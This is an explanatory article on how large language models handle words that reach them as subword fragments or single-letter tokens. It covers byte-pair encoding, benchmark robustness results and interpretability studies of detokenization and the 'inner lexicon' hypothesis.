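# How language models represent words that reach them as separate letters or fragments

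## What a model receives when a word is split

A large language model is a neural network that learns, from a great deal of text, to predict how a text continues. Before the network processes any text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. The network receives one number for each token, not the letters or words themselves. A common English word is usually a single token. A rare word, a misspelled word or a word with spaces typed into it usually becomes several tokens.

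Models often handle split words surprisingly well. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct text in which every character was its own token. The model had not been trained on text in this form, but it kept an average of 90.8% of its usual performance across 20 benchmarks. Researchers have since tried to find out whether the network assembles something like the whole word from the pieces, at what point it does so, and whether its answers depend on the result.

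### Tokens and byte-pair encoding

Many current models, including the Llama and Qwen families, use a tokenization method called byte-pair encoding, or BPE. It began in 1994 as a data compression method, and *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted it to words. The procedure starts with single characters, counts every adjacent pair in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new unit, and then repeats the count and merge.

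Hugging Face's tutorial *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization* uses a corpus of five distinct words: "hug" (10 occurrences), "pug" (5), "pun" (12), "bun" (4) and "hugs" (5). The most common pair is "u" and "g", with 20 occurrences, so "ug" becomes a token. The next merge joins "u" and "n" (16 occurrences) into "un", and the one after that joins "h" and "ug" (15) into "hug". The tokenizer stores these merges in the order it learned them. To encode new text, it splits the text into characters and applies the merges in that order, so "bug" becomes "b" and "ug", and "hugs" becomes "hug" and "s".

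Real vocabularies are larger. The vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, contains the 256 possible byte values, 50,000 tokens made by merging, and one special token. In a notebook by Raschka, GPT-2's tokenizer turns the 17 characters of "This is some text" into four tokens, numbered 1212, 318, 617 and 2420. Which words get their own token depends on the text used to build the vocabulary. *TokSuite* (2025) gives the example of the typo "teh", which is more likely to become a token if the tokenizer was trained on web pages than on edited prose.

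BPE applies its merges in a fixed order, so it has exactly one output for any given string, called the canonical tokenization. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) sets this out formally. The vocabulary also contains the smaller pieces, and other sequences of them that spell the same string are called non-canonical tokenizations. A word of n letters has n − 1 places where a cut could fall, so it can be cut in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, or 16 for a five-letter word. Some of the 16 may be unavailable, because each piece has to be in the vocabulary.

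Token numbers don't show that two sequences spell the same word. *Say Anything but This* (Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee, 2026) examined one tokenizer in which "unbelievable" is token 66917, and the split into "un", "bel" and "ievable" is 602, 8145, 179086. The network has to learn any connection between the two, and Ayoobi and his co-authors think it often fails to. They put brackets around some words in news articles and asked open models to replace those words. In some of the more than 11,000 trials, the model returned the same word in different tokens, and they take this to mean that it had treated the new tokens as a new word. The brackets themselves may account for some of these cases, because a word right after a bracket has no space before it, and that alone can change the token, as the next example shows.

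### One word in four forms

The table below uses the word "table" at the start of a text as its example. A dot separates tokens, and ␣ stands for a space that belongs to a token.

| Form | Tokens | Number of tokens | String that the tokens spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | table | 1 | "table" |
| Two fragments | ta · ble | 2 | "table" |
| Letter tokens | t · a · b · l · e | 5 | "table" |
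| Typed spaces | t · ␣a · ␣b · ␣l · ␣e | 5 | "t a b l e" |

The single token "table", the two fragments ta·ble and the five letter tokens t·a·b·l·e all spell the same word. Typing "table" always produces the single token. To feed the network either of the other versions, a researcher has to bypass the tokenizer's normal procedure and supply the token numbers directly. Splitting an unchanged string this way, with one token per character, is called character-level tokenization.

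The string "t a b l e", by contrast, is spaced-out text. It has nine characters, four of them spaces, and anyone can type it. Although the string is unusual, its tokenization is canonical, meaning it is the one the tokenizer normally produces for that string.

The two five-token sequences share only the initial "t", although they look alike on the page. Many tokenizers attach a space to whatever follows it, so a letter with a space before it has a separate vocabulary entry. In GPT-2, the first two entries after the 256 single bytes are "␣t" and "␣a". *Mind the Gap* (2025) shows that in Meta's Llama 3.1, "D" is token 35 and "␣D" is token 423. In the same paper's experiments, accuracy on multiple-choice questions shifted by up to 11% when the only change was whether the space before the answer letter was its own token or part of the letter's token.

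A vocabulary can also store the same word in several forms. Land and Meister (2026), in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, looked up the 10,000 most frequent English words in cl100k, an OpenAI vocabulary. It stores 3,784 of them whole, in an average of 4.2 forms each, counting versions with and without a leading space and with different capitalization. The model learns a separate vector for each form from that form's own occurrences. For 5,178 words in the vocabulary, only one of the two forms, with or without the space, is a single token, and the other is split. For example, "␣together" can be one token while "together", without the space, is split into "to" and "gether". So a word can reach a model in fragments even when the text is spelled correctly.

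Typing spaces between letters also hides word boundaries, which finer tokenization does not. When "the cat" is split into characters, the space between the words remains a separate character. In "t h e c a t", the gap between e and c looks like every other gap, so the reader has to infer the word boundary from the letters. Sometimes the letters allow two readings, as in "n o w h e r e", which could be "nowhere" or "now here". Experiments on letter tokens may also differ in whether they keep the spaces between words. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines its input as the same string in single characters but also describes it as having no explicit word boundaries. If the spaces between words were missing, the models faced a somewhat harder task than the definition implies.

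### Inside the network

For each token number, the network looks up a vector called the token's embedding. In Llama 2 7B, a Meta model used in several of the experiments, this is a list of 4,096 numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (32 in this model), each with two parts. The first part, attention, moves information between positions. For each position, it computes how much weight to give the other positions and brings in a weighted mixture of their information. The second part, the MLP, which some papers call the feed-forward network, then transforms the vector at each position separately.

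Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the vector h at position i after layer ℓ is

hᵢ(ℓ) = hᵢ(ℓ − 1) + aᵢ(ℓ) + mᵢ(ℓ)

where a is the contribution of attention and m that of the MLP. The running sum is the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the hidden state at that position.

Attention in these models lets a token draw on earlier tokens but never on later ones, as Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation explains. The hidden state at "ta" is therefore the same in every layer whether "ble" or "lent" comes next. The model first has all the letters of "table" at "ble", or at "e" if they arrive one by one. An earlier position can hold a guess, which may be a good one after "t", "a", "b" and "l", but it cannot hold a representation based on the complete spelling. Even at "e" the word may be unfinished, since a "t" could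 follow and turn it into "tablet".

For this reason, most experiments examine the last token of a split word. Combining the word's tokens into a representation of the whole word is called detokenization. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) traces the term to work from 2022 and 2023.

### How researchers read and alter hidden states

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from hidden states. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) built one to distinguish 10,000 real words of two to four tokens from nonwords. They made the nonwords by shuffling the tokens of the real words, but kept tokens such as "ing" in their usual position so that the probe could not identify nonwords by their odd endings. They also ran the probe one token before the end of longer words, to check that it was not just detecting which tokens tend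 to occur together. These controls were needed because a successful probe shows only that hidden states differ with the property or with something correlated with it. It cannot show whether later layers use that difference.

The logit lens compares a hidden state with the vector of every token in the vocabulary and lists the closest matches. These vectors can be the model's input embeddings, which represent the tokens it receives, or its output embeddings, which it uses to score candidates for the next token. Some models use one set for both. Researchers usually use output embeddings to study what the model is about to predict. Kaplan and colleagues used input embeddings because they wanted to identify the word that had just come in. Yang and colleagues also used input embeddings. They computed softmax(W·h), where W is the input embedding matrix and h is the hidden state, and counted a word's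 token as recovered if it was among the five best matches at any position in the text. This rule is generous because the token can appear among the matches at positions outside the word's own letters, so they also ran a stricter version as a check. The lens can only identify tokens in the vocabulary. Failing to find a word is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it, because a middle layer may encode the word in a form that resembles neither set of embeddings.

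Patchscopes avoids the vocabulary limit by having the model express a hidden state in words. Kaplan and colleagues took the hidden state at a word's last token and inserted it in place of X in a new prompt, "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". If the model writes out the word, that single vector must have carried enough information to identify it, even if the word has no token of its own. However, the model's full computation on the new prompt may fill in what the vector only partly specified. Failure is also ambiguous, because the vector comes from a middle layer and is inserted at the bottom, where the model may be unable to use it.

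Busigin and Pinter ran each word once as a single token and once split in two, and compared the hidden states at the last token in the next-to-last layer. They used cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, u·v / (|u| |v|), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. High similarity could reflect something other than the word, so they also compared the model's predictions. Among the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, the model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction for the intact word 78% of the time, against 24% for the lowest fifth. For example, the predictions after ad·vanced are nearly those for the whole word, but after advance·d, which has a low score, the model predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently taking the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". The method can't be used on words that tokenizers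 always split, because it needs a single-token form for comparison.

Activation patching copies an internal vector from one run into another. Busigin and Pinter paired po·or, from which Llama 2 forms "poor" well, with err·or, from which it forms "error" badly. They copied the output of one component at the position of "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run, let that run finish, and measured how close the result had come to "poor":

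share of gap closed = (patched − target) / (source − target)

Each term measures similarity to the intact word "poor" in one of three runs: the altered run, the unaltered "error" run (the target), and the unaltered "poor" run (the source). A value near 1 means that the copied vector was enough to change the outcome for these inputs. It doesn't show whether the vector held the finished word or only information that later layers needed.

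Ablation removes part of a model's computation and measures how much worse the model performs. A crude version sets a component's output to zero, and a finer one removes a single direction from the hidden state h. Yang and colleagues used the finer version at the positions of a word's letters, replacing h with h − ⟨h, w⟩w, where w is the output embedding of the word's token. If w has length one, this removes exactly the part of h that lies along w. If answers get worse, either the model relied on what was removed or the ablation put the network in a state that doesn't occur in normal use. Removing a random direction of the same size helps to distinguish these explanations. If answers stay the same, the model may still have used the word but had another way to get the answer.

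A model does not necessarily use the information that an observer can read out of its hidden states. Suppose the logit lens finds "table" at the letter "e" in layer 10, and the model then correctly answers a question about furniture. The answer may have depended on that representation, or the model may have reached it some other way and produced the readable word as a by-product, a possibility that Yang and colleagues raise about their own decoding results. Patching and ablation can distinguish between these explanations, within the limits above, but probes, the logit lens, Patchscopes and cosine similarity cannot, however strong their results.

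### Four possible explanations

One explanation is that the model rebuilds the word. Early layers combine the pieces at the last token into a vector close to the one the intact word would have produced, and later layers use that vector. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that models have an inner lexicon, a store of recognisable words larger than the token vocabulary. If they are right, the whole word should become readable at its last token before the model forms its answer, whether the word appears alone or in a sentence. Deleting the rebuilt word should make the answers worse, and so should blocking attention among the word's letters, because the model could then not combine them.

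Yang and colleagues' alternative to their own hypothesis is that the model reasons over the letters directly and never forms a unit for the word. Any whole-word representation that can be read from the model would then be incidental, and removing it would have little effect. Blocking attention within the word should also matter little, as long as later positions can still attend to every letter. Good results on spelling tasks would not distinguish the two hypotheses, because a model that rebuilds words still has the separate letters at their own positions.

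A model could guess a split word from context without rebuilding it or paying much attention to its spelling. In "She laid the plates on the t a b l e", the last word is easy to predict from the rest of the sentence. A model that relies on context should do badly with single words and random lists, and it should make mistakes when the sentence suggests the wrong word. Given "She laid the plates on the c a b l e", it should tend to answer as if the word were "table". The expected word might also become readable before its final letter has arrived, which would seldom be possible from the letters alone.

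The last candidate explanation applies only to typed spaces. If training text contains enough words in spaced spelling, a model could have learned "t a b l e" as a familiar sequence without learning a general method for joining letters. It should then do much better on common words than on rare ones, and better on regular spacing than on irregular spacing. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer*, devised inputs that suit this test: "in for mation", "in fo rm a tion" and "i n f o r m a t i o n". A model should do worst on the fully spaced version if difficulty depends on the number of cuts, but could do best on it if familiarity matters. This explanation is of little use for character-level tokenization, because an ordinary BPE tokenizer does not produce t·a·b·l·e from the string "table", and a model trained on its output has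 had no chance to get used to that sequence.

More than one of these can be true. Context may narrow the words that a model is likely to rebuild, and the model may have learned to rebuild them through repeated exposure to spaced spellings. The answer may also vary with the input. For example, a model could join ta·ble into a word within a few layers but rely heavily on context for "t h e c a t", where it must first work out which letters belong together.

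## How well models answer when text is fed to them letter by letter

The most direct test of how models cope with letter tokens is to give them ordinary test questions in that form and count the correct answers. Zheng and colleagues did this with Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. All three models were instruction-tuned, which means their developers trained them first to continue text and then to answer requests. A base model has had only the first stage of training.

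The 20 benchmarks covered school science, common sense, general knowledge, mathematics and reading comprehension. Eleven were multiple choice, and nine asked for a written answer. The models received each question in its canonical tokenization, in letter tokens, and in a random tokenization. To produce the random tokenization, a program chose among all possible ways of splitting each canonical token, including leaving it whole, with equal probability. If all 16 ways of splitting "table" are available, a random split has three pieces on average, halfway between the single token and the five letters.

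### Scores on 20 benchmarks

With random tokenization, Qwen kept an average of 93.4% of its normal score, Llama 87.7% and OLMo 73.1%. With letter tokens, Qwen kept 90.8%, Llama 79.4% and OLMo 62.0%. Results on individual benchmarks differ a good deal from these averages. Each cell in the table gives the score in percent with normal tokens, followed by the score with letter tokens.

| Benchmark | Task | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
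|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | school science, 4 options | 94.4 → 90.8 | 91.3 → 69.8 | 85.4 → 36.4 |
| MMLU | many subjects, 4 options | 71.7 → 64.4 | 68.2 → 44.2 | 59.5 → 30.4 |
| Winograd | what a pronoun refers to, 2 options | 72.4 → 45.8 | 74.4 → 61.4 | 72.4 → 53.4 |
| TriviaQA | general knowledge, written | 70.0 → 66.2 | 76.6 → 63.0 | 70.0 → 35.2 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics, written | 87.3 → 78.8 | 82.0 → 66.0 | 73.9 → 38.1 |
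| DROP | questions about a passage, written | 88.2 → 88.2 | 88.8 → 83.8 | 77.0 → 69.4 |
| CUTE | changing letters, words and sentences, written | 70.0 → 61.2 | 68.0 → 52.7 | 55.3 → 49.6 |

Qwen lost nothing on DROP, but on Winograd it scored below the 50% that guessing would give. The percentages retained overstate how much ability the weaker models kept, because guessing on a four-option test still scores about 25%. OLMo's 30.4% on MMLU is 51% of its normal score, but OLMo kept only about 16% of its normal margin over guessing. Qwen kept about 84% of its margin. So Qwen handled letter tokens well, while OLMo lost most of its ability on several multiple-choice tests.

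AlpacaEval uses open requests, so guessing is not an issue. Another language model compares two answers to each request. Zheng and colleagues used this test to compare each model's answers to requests split into letters with the same model's answers to requests tokenized normally. If the split made no difference, the answers to the split requests would win half the time. They won 48.2% of the time for Qwen, 42.5% for Llama and 38.7% for OLMo.

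### Finer splits and newer models

Scores usually fell further with letter tokens than with random pieces, and Zheng and colleagues tested whether the fall is gradual. They used BPE-dropout, which skips each of the tokenizer's merges with a set probability and so leaves more of the text in small pieces. They varied this probability from 0.1 to 0.9 and sorted the results by how many times longer the token sequence had become. Performance generally declined as the sequences grew, and a trend this consistent would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.003).

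Splitting text more finely also makes the input longer, and the extra length could be what causes the drop in performance. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, controlled for this on science questions from the ARC benchmark. They kept only alternative tokenizations whose length was within 5% of the normal one, so the text was cut in different places but into about as many pieces. Most of the drop remained, so unfamiliar pieces lower performance even when the input is about the same length.

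In an analysis of the English questions, models were also less likely to answer correctly after re-splitting when the normal tokenization already split the question's words into more tokens. Among questions with the same result under normal tokenization, each additional token per word in that tokenization cut the odds of a correct answer after re-splitting to about a third.

Their main experiment used two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma-3-12B, as well as the Llama model that Zheng and colleagues had tested. The figures below are averages over six benchmarks and 27 languages, and the losses vary considerably between languages.

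| Model | Normal score | Loss with random tokenization | Loss with letter tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9 | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.7 | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 74.4 | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Zheng and colleagues concluded that stronger models are generally more robust, because their three models ranked in the same order on ability and robustness. The newer results only partly support this. Llama and Qwen3 have almost the same normal score, but Llama loses more than twice as much when the text arrives in letters. Gemma is the strongest of the three but loses more than Qwen3. In the earlier data, too, Llama beat Qwen-2.5 on TriviaQA with normal tokens but then lost 13.6 points, while Qwen-2.5 lost 3.8. Something besides general ability in how developers build or train particular models must also affect robustness, but neither set of experiments identifies it.

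Comparing sizes within one family removes some of these differences. Ghosh and Jyothi tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on random tokenizations. As size increased, the loss in score on MLQA, which asks questions about a passage, shrank from 14.6% to 12.0% and then 10.8%. On a set of mathematics problems, it shrank from 21.1% to 19.9% and then 16.2%, although the score with normal tokens hardly changed with size. The smallest model often failed to follow the instructions on multiple-choice tests even with normal tokens, so its results there are of no use. Larger models seem somewhat more robust, but none of the models in these experiments has more than 14 billion parameters, so how much of the loss remains in the far larger models now in use is unclear.

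The two groups also disagree about which kind of question causes the larger drop in performance. All three of Zheng and colleagues' models lost less on written answers than on multiple choice. They explain this by noting that the models write in normal tokens whatever the form of the question, so a model that writes a longer answer soon has some normal text of its own to work from. Ghosh and Jyothi concluded the opposite, that short written answers are more fragile, but their figures are mixed. With letter tokens, Gemma lost 16 to 18% on the two written tests and 19 to 27% on the four multiple-choice ones. Neither comparison settles the matter, because the benchmarks differ in much besides the form of the answer.

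### Tasks where a different split helps

Letter tokens might help a model answer questions about spelling, because the model receives each letter separately. Zheng and colleagues built three tasks to test this and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | Normal tokens | Letter tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Count the most common letter in a word | 66.5 | 73.5 |
| List words whose first letters spell a given five-letter string | 49.7 | 57.4 |
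| Choose the right description of a piece of code, 4 options | 68.6 | 82.9 |

Separating the letters improved counting modestly, but more than a quarter of the answers were still wrong. The model still has to keep count after the letters are separated. According to *CharBench* (2025), a set of tests on letters and their positions, counting accuracy depends strongly on how many times the letter occurs and less on how the tokenizer splits the word.

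Other spelling tests don't show the same benefit. CUTE includes tasks such as inserting and deleting letters, and all three models did worse on it with letter tokens, Llama by 15 points. It also contains tasks on whole words and sentences, which may account for some of the loss. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) used more focused questions, such as which word has the most b's or which ends in "o". The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, with ten solved examples in its prompt, got 83.9% right with normal tokens and 70.3% when the question was tokenized randomly. Random pieces expose fewer letters than full separation does, so this result doesn't directly contradict the earlier benefit, but it does mean that splitting words more finely doesn't always improve spelling.

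The largest gain, on code, is also the hardest to explain. Zheng and colleagues suggest that letter tokens may give the model better access to spelling, but spelling out keywords is of little use in working out whether a program checks that a matrix is symmetric. Splitting code into letters also produces more tokens, which give the network more positions at which to compute, and that could help even if spelling doesn't matter. Testing the same code split into other small pieces would help to separate these explanations.

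Re-splitting a prompt can also lead to a correct answer simply by varying the model's output. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, gave OLMo-2-7B-Instruct 164 programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark, each in up to 151 tokenizations. The model solved a few problems only when the prompt had an unusual tokenization. But it solved more problems overall when they kept the normal tokenization and sampled its answers with some randomness, so the extra solutions don't mean that the unusual tokens were easier to read.

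Zheng and colleagues' biggest improvement, from 36.5% to 70.2%, was in adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers, and it involved no letter tokens. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849·207·991·3. The researchers instead grouped them from the right, the way commas are placed in large numbers, which gives 8·492·079·913. If the other number is 4·877·278·482, the last groups, 913 and 482, add up to 1,395, so the sum ends in 395 and 1 carries into the next group. Each number takes four tokens either way, so the gain comes from splitting the digits in more useful places and is unrelated to how well a model reads separate letters.

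### Why base models write nonsense

Zheng and colleagues used only instruction-tuned models in their main experiment. When they gave base models requests in letter tokens, the output was mostly garbled. One request was for a recipe, from someone who liked having guests. The base model replied with misspelled and repeated phrases, such as "enjoy haviin gauests at your hoome". It had evidently identified the topic but couldn't write a normal reply.

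To find out when this changes, the researchers followed two families of models, OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, through training. The base model first goes through supervised fine-tuning, where it learns from example requests with good answers. It is then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning. The researchers gave the model from each stage AlpacaEval requests in letter tokens. They measured spelling as the share of output words found in a list of 10,000 common English words. They also measured grammar and how often the answers beat the same model's answers to normal requests. The best base model scored 0.317 for spelling and 0.260 for grammar. Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning.

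The grammar score adds less information than it seems to, because the researchers set it to zero for any answer that scored under 0.5 for spelling. They did this because a model that repeats one letter over and over makes no detectable grammatical mistakes.

They then fine-tuned a smaller base model, Llama-3.2-1B, and changed one part of the procedure at a time to see which part was responsible. The standard version scored 0.786 for spelling on letter-token requests.

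In standard fine-tuning, the model learns only from its errors in predicting the answer. Having it also learn from its errors in predicting the request, as in the training of a base model, left the robustness intact. So did replacing the usual chat template, the special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, with the plain words "Question:" and "Answer:". When the researchers removed the template and joined each request directly to its answer, the spelling score fell to 0.07.

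Zheng and colleagues also kept the template but removed the requests. They split each answer in two, presented the first part as the user's turn, and trained the model to produce the rest. The spelling score reached only 0.181, so the template's markers don't help when the text after them only continues the text before them. They conclude that the model has to learn from two distinct turns with a visible boundary between them. This helps explain the failure, because a base model continues a text in the style in which it began, while a model trained on requests and answers has learned that the answer need not look like the request.

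These ablations used one small model and one fine-tuning dataset, and they measured the quality of writing. They don't show how much of the letter-token text a base model takes in before it starts to write. Steger and colleagues' experiment bears on this because their base model didn't have to write anything. They kept the candidate answers in normal tokens and took the one to which the model gave the highest probability as its choice. When they re-split the question at random, accuracy fell from 78.1% to 71.3% on ARC-Easy, from 92.0% to 84.6% on COPA, a test of cause and effect, and from 68.3% to 63.0% on a set of common-sense questions. A model may give some wrong answers a low probability even when it can't make sense of the question, which would keep the scores up. Still, the results fit the idea that a base model can take in much of a re-split text even if its own writing goes wrong.

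Jain and colleagues' results also weaken the case that the ability originates in supervised fine-tuning. They tested OLMo-2-7B on HumanEval at successive points in its training. Its success with both re-split and normal prompts rose gradually while it was still a base model, then jumped at supervised fine-tuning. They conclude that robustness to re-splitting follows general competence and is not a separate skill. However, some of their re-split prompts left most tokens whole, which made the base model's task easier than if every prompt had been split into letters. Zheng and colleagues also account for general competence, by comparing each model with itself, and their results still favour the fine-tuned models. Taken together, the two studies most likely mean that a base model already extracts a good deal of information from re-split text, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to answer in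 normal prose.

### Whether the models take the words for misspelled

Zheng and colleagues propose a more specific explanation, that both base and instruction-tuned models represent the meanings of words split into letter tokens but process them as misspelled. A base model then reproduces the apparent misspellings, while an instruction-tuned model answers fluently, as it would answer a person who types badly. They tested this on both versions of Llama-3.1-8B with 500 common English words.

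In the Word Repeat task, each prompt contained an instruction to repeat each word "while correcting any typos", one example, and then a word in letter tokens. The base model got 90.8% right and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%. No sentence surrounded the words, so the models could not have guessed them from context. The base model's score also shows that it can produce clean spelling from letter tokens when prompted to do so.

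However, the mention of typos makes the result harder to interpret, because it encourages the model to treat the input as a misspelled word and look for the nearest real one. Success therefore doesn't show that the model would have noticed a misspelling without the hint. The model also doesn't need to know what a word means to repeat it, and could even produce the right string by copying the letters without identifying the word. Asking for a synonym or a definition, without mentioning typos, would test understanding better.

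The second task gave the model two options, a correctly spelled word split into letter tokens and a misspelling of it in normal tokens, such as "farmer" and "farme". After ten examples, the model had to pick the misspelled one. The base model was right 48.2% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%. Zheng and colleagues consider both scores to be at chance and infer that the models treat the letter-token word as misspelled too.

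Calling the instruction-tuned model's score of 55.8% "chance" is slightly too strong. If each of the 500 words supplied one question, guessing would score between about 45.6% and 54.4% in 95 of 100 such tests. A more serious problem is that a model could score 50% for several reasons. Both words might look misspelled to it, as the explanation requires, or it might be unable to judge spelling in this format at all. Running the same test with both words in normal tokens would distinguish these cases, because a high score would mean that the letter tokens cause the confusion. Zheng and colleagues report no such comparison.

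Another possible explanation for the garbled output is that, after a long run of single-letter tokens, a base model predicts more of them and so writes its answer letter by letter. It has had little training in that, so it could easily double a letter or lose its place. Checking whether the garbled answers consist of letter tokens would help to decide between the two explanations.

Jain and colleagues compared re-split prompts with prompts that contained real typos. During the training of the OLMo-2-7B base model, they measured how far each kind of change moved the hidden state at the end of the prompt. For both kinds, the average shift shrank over training in every layer they examined except the last, where it grew. So the model learned to discount both kinds of change to some extent. This is compatible with the misspelling account, but the model could learn to discount both without treating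 re-split text as a kind of typo.

These scores cannot show whether a model rebuilds the words, works directly from the letters or guesses from context. To distinguish these possibilities, Yang and colleagues examined the hidden states of instruction-tuned models on four of the same benchmarks.

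## Fragments of a word become readable as the whole word

Words reach models as ordinary fragments far more often than as single letters, and researchers first looked for rebuilt words in that easier condition. The central study, *From Tokens to Words* by Kaplan and colleagues, sets out the inner-lexicon account. The idea that early layers put words back together is about two years older and comes from work on individual neurons.

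### Where the term detokenization comes from

A neuron in a language model is a number inside an MLP that becomes large when the input matches some pattern. Many neurons respond to several unrelated patterns, which makes them hard to interpret. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) changed the function that determines how strongly neurons respond, hoping that more of them would each match a single recognisable pattern.

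In the early layers of the resulting models, Elhage and colleagues found neurons that responded to words spread over several tokens. One became active at "ing" when the previous token was "Trend", so its activity marked the word "Trending" and not just the ending. They called this step de-tokenization. The late layers contained neurons for the reverse step, re-tokenization. One became active at "st" and made "rag" more likely as the next token, which helps a model write "stragglers" as st·rag·glers.

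To interpret a neuron, they read the passages in which it was most active and looked for a common theme. They called their picture of early and late layers very preliminary, and they later added a note warning that such passages show only what a neuron responds to when it is strongly active.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched seven of EleutherAI's Pythia models for neurons that respond to 21 two-word terms such as "social security". They found many neurons that were active for a term but not when either word was paired with a different one. But in a much larger sample of text, the same neurons were also active for many unrelated phrases, so no single neuron was enough to identify "social security". The summed activity of three such neurons, though, separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination in the sample.

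They concluded that early layers hold a large "pseudo-vocabulary" of words and phrases, each represented across several shared neurons. Phrases can share neurons because only one two-token phrase can end at each position, so phrases that use the same neurons never occur at the same position.

In 2024, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark generalized these observations into a claim about the first stage of a model's processing. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes their "detokenization hypothesis" as the idea that early layers use nearby context to turn raw tokens into coherent entities. Much of the evidence so far came from selected examples, but Kaplan and colleagues examined thousands of words, mainly in Llama 2 7B.

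### Telling words from shuffled fragments

Their first experiment tested whether hidden states differ between real words and nonwords made by shuffling the words' tokens. The 10,000 real words came from Project Gutenberg books; 53% had two tokens, 37.3% had three and the rest had four. The probe, a nearest-neighbour classifier, classified each new item as a real word or a nonword based on the four labelled items whose hidden states at the last token were closest to its own.

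In the first layers, accuracy was close to the 50% that guessing would give. It climbed between layers 2 and 6, reached 89% at layer 13, and fell slightly after layer 20. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B showed the same pattern.

The test on the second-to-last token checks whether the probe was only detecting tokens that often occur together. In un·h·appiness, for example, it uses the hidden state at "h". The sequence un·h occurs at least as often as un·h·appiness, since every occurrence of the full word contains it, so a probe that relied on frequency should have done about as well at "h" as at "appiness". Accuracy at the second-to-last token reached only 61%, 28 points lower than at the last token, so the difference between words and nonwords develops mostly once the word is complete. The second-to-last test left out two-token words, so the two results aren't perfectly comparable, but that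 is unlikely to account for so large a gap.

The probe's mistakes don't entirely fit the idea of a lexicon. It classed "Unitarianism" as a nonword, which Kaplan and colleagues attribute to missing entries for rare words. But it also accepted "quadruropic" and "nonwith", which shouldn't be in any store of English words. So the hidden states must partly reflect how much a sequence resembles a word, and 89% accuracy doesn't mean the model has identified 89% of the words. The researchers had to recover particular words to show that the model had identified them.

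### Recovering the word from its last token

In the second experiment, the researchers took single-token words of more than three letters from Wikipedia articles and split each one at random into two to five pieces, such as ca·ts for "cats". They gave the model the 100 tokens that preceded the word in the article, followed by the pieces. At each layer, they applied the logit lens to the hidden state at the last piece and checked whether the closest of the vocabulary's 32,000 input embeddings was the original word's.

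They then repeated the test with typos, swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting a letter or inserting one. A typo usually makes the tokenizer split the word. For example, "development" with an extra "f" becomes dev·elf·op·ment. Typos also change the string itself, so the model has to recover the correct word from a misspelling.

The third experiment used words that have no token of their own. The logit lens cannot identify these, so the researchers used Patchscopes and counted how often the model repeated the word correctly.

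| Input to Llama 2 7B | Method | Recovered at the best layer | Recovered in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token words cut into 2–5 pieces | logit lens | over 80% (layer 15) | 93.2% |
| Single-token words with a typo | logit lens | about 40% (around layer 15) | 66% |
| Words that normally have several tokens | Patchscopes | 64% (layers 5–7) | 77.4% |

Each word has 32 chances to match in the last column, one per layer, but random matches add little to the figures. With the logit lens, a random match has a probability of about 1 in 32,000 at each layer, and with Patchscopes the model has to write out the whole word.

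Context could be a more serious problem, because a hundred tokens of an article often make the next word easy to guess and may already contain it. Kaplan and colleagues therefore also ran the experiments without the preceding text. Recovery fell only slightly, so the pieces alone must have been enough for most words. Separate experiments address how far models recognise badly scrambled words and how far they guess them.

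Patchscopes recovered words at earlier layers than the logit lens did, although the two tests used different words. The logit lens succeeds only if the hidden state resembles the word's input embedding. With Patchscopes, the model can use its remaining computation to interpret a vector that doesn't resemble any embedding. By about layer 5, the hidden state may therefore contain enough information to identify the word, but it may not resemble the word's input embedding until later. After layer 15 the resemblance fades, possibly because the model has begun to represent the next token.

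The 22.6% of words that Patchscopes never recovered might be missing from the inner lexicon, as Kaplan and colleagues suggest. The model might also represent some of them in a form that Patchscopes cannot detect. Success rates also varied with the kind of text. In a similar test that the researchers ran later, about 73% of words from English Wikipedia passed, compared with 58% from biomedical abstracts and only 16% from Arabic Wikipedia. This pattern would be expected if a model recognises words that appeared often in its training data.

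Success with Patchscopes also has two possible explanations. To repeat "unhappiness", the model has to produce "un", "h" and "appiness" in order. The hidden state could identify the word, or it could contain only a list of the three tokens. If it contained a list, the model should also be able to repeat shuffled nonwords, but Kaplan and colleagues do not report testing this.

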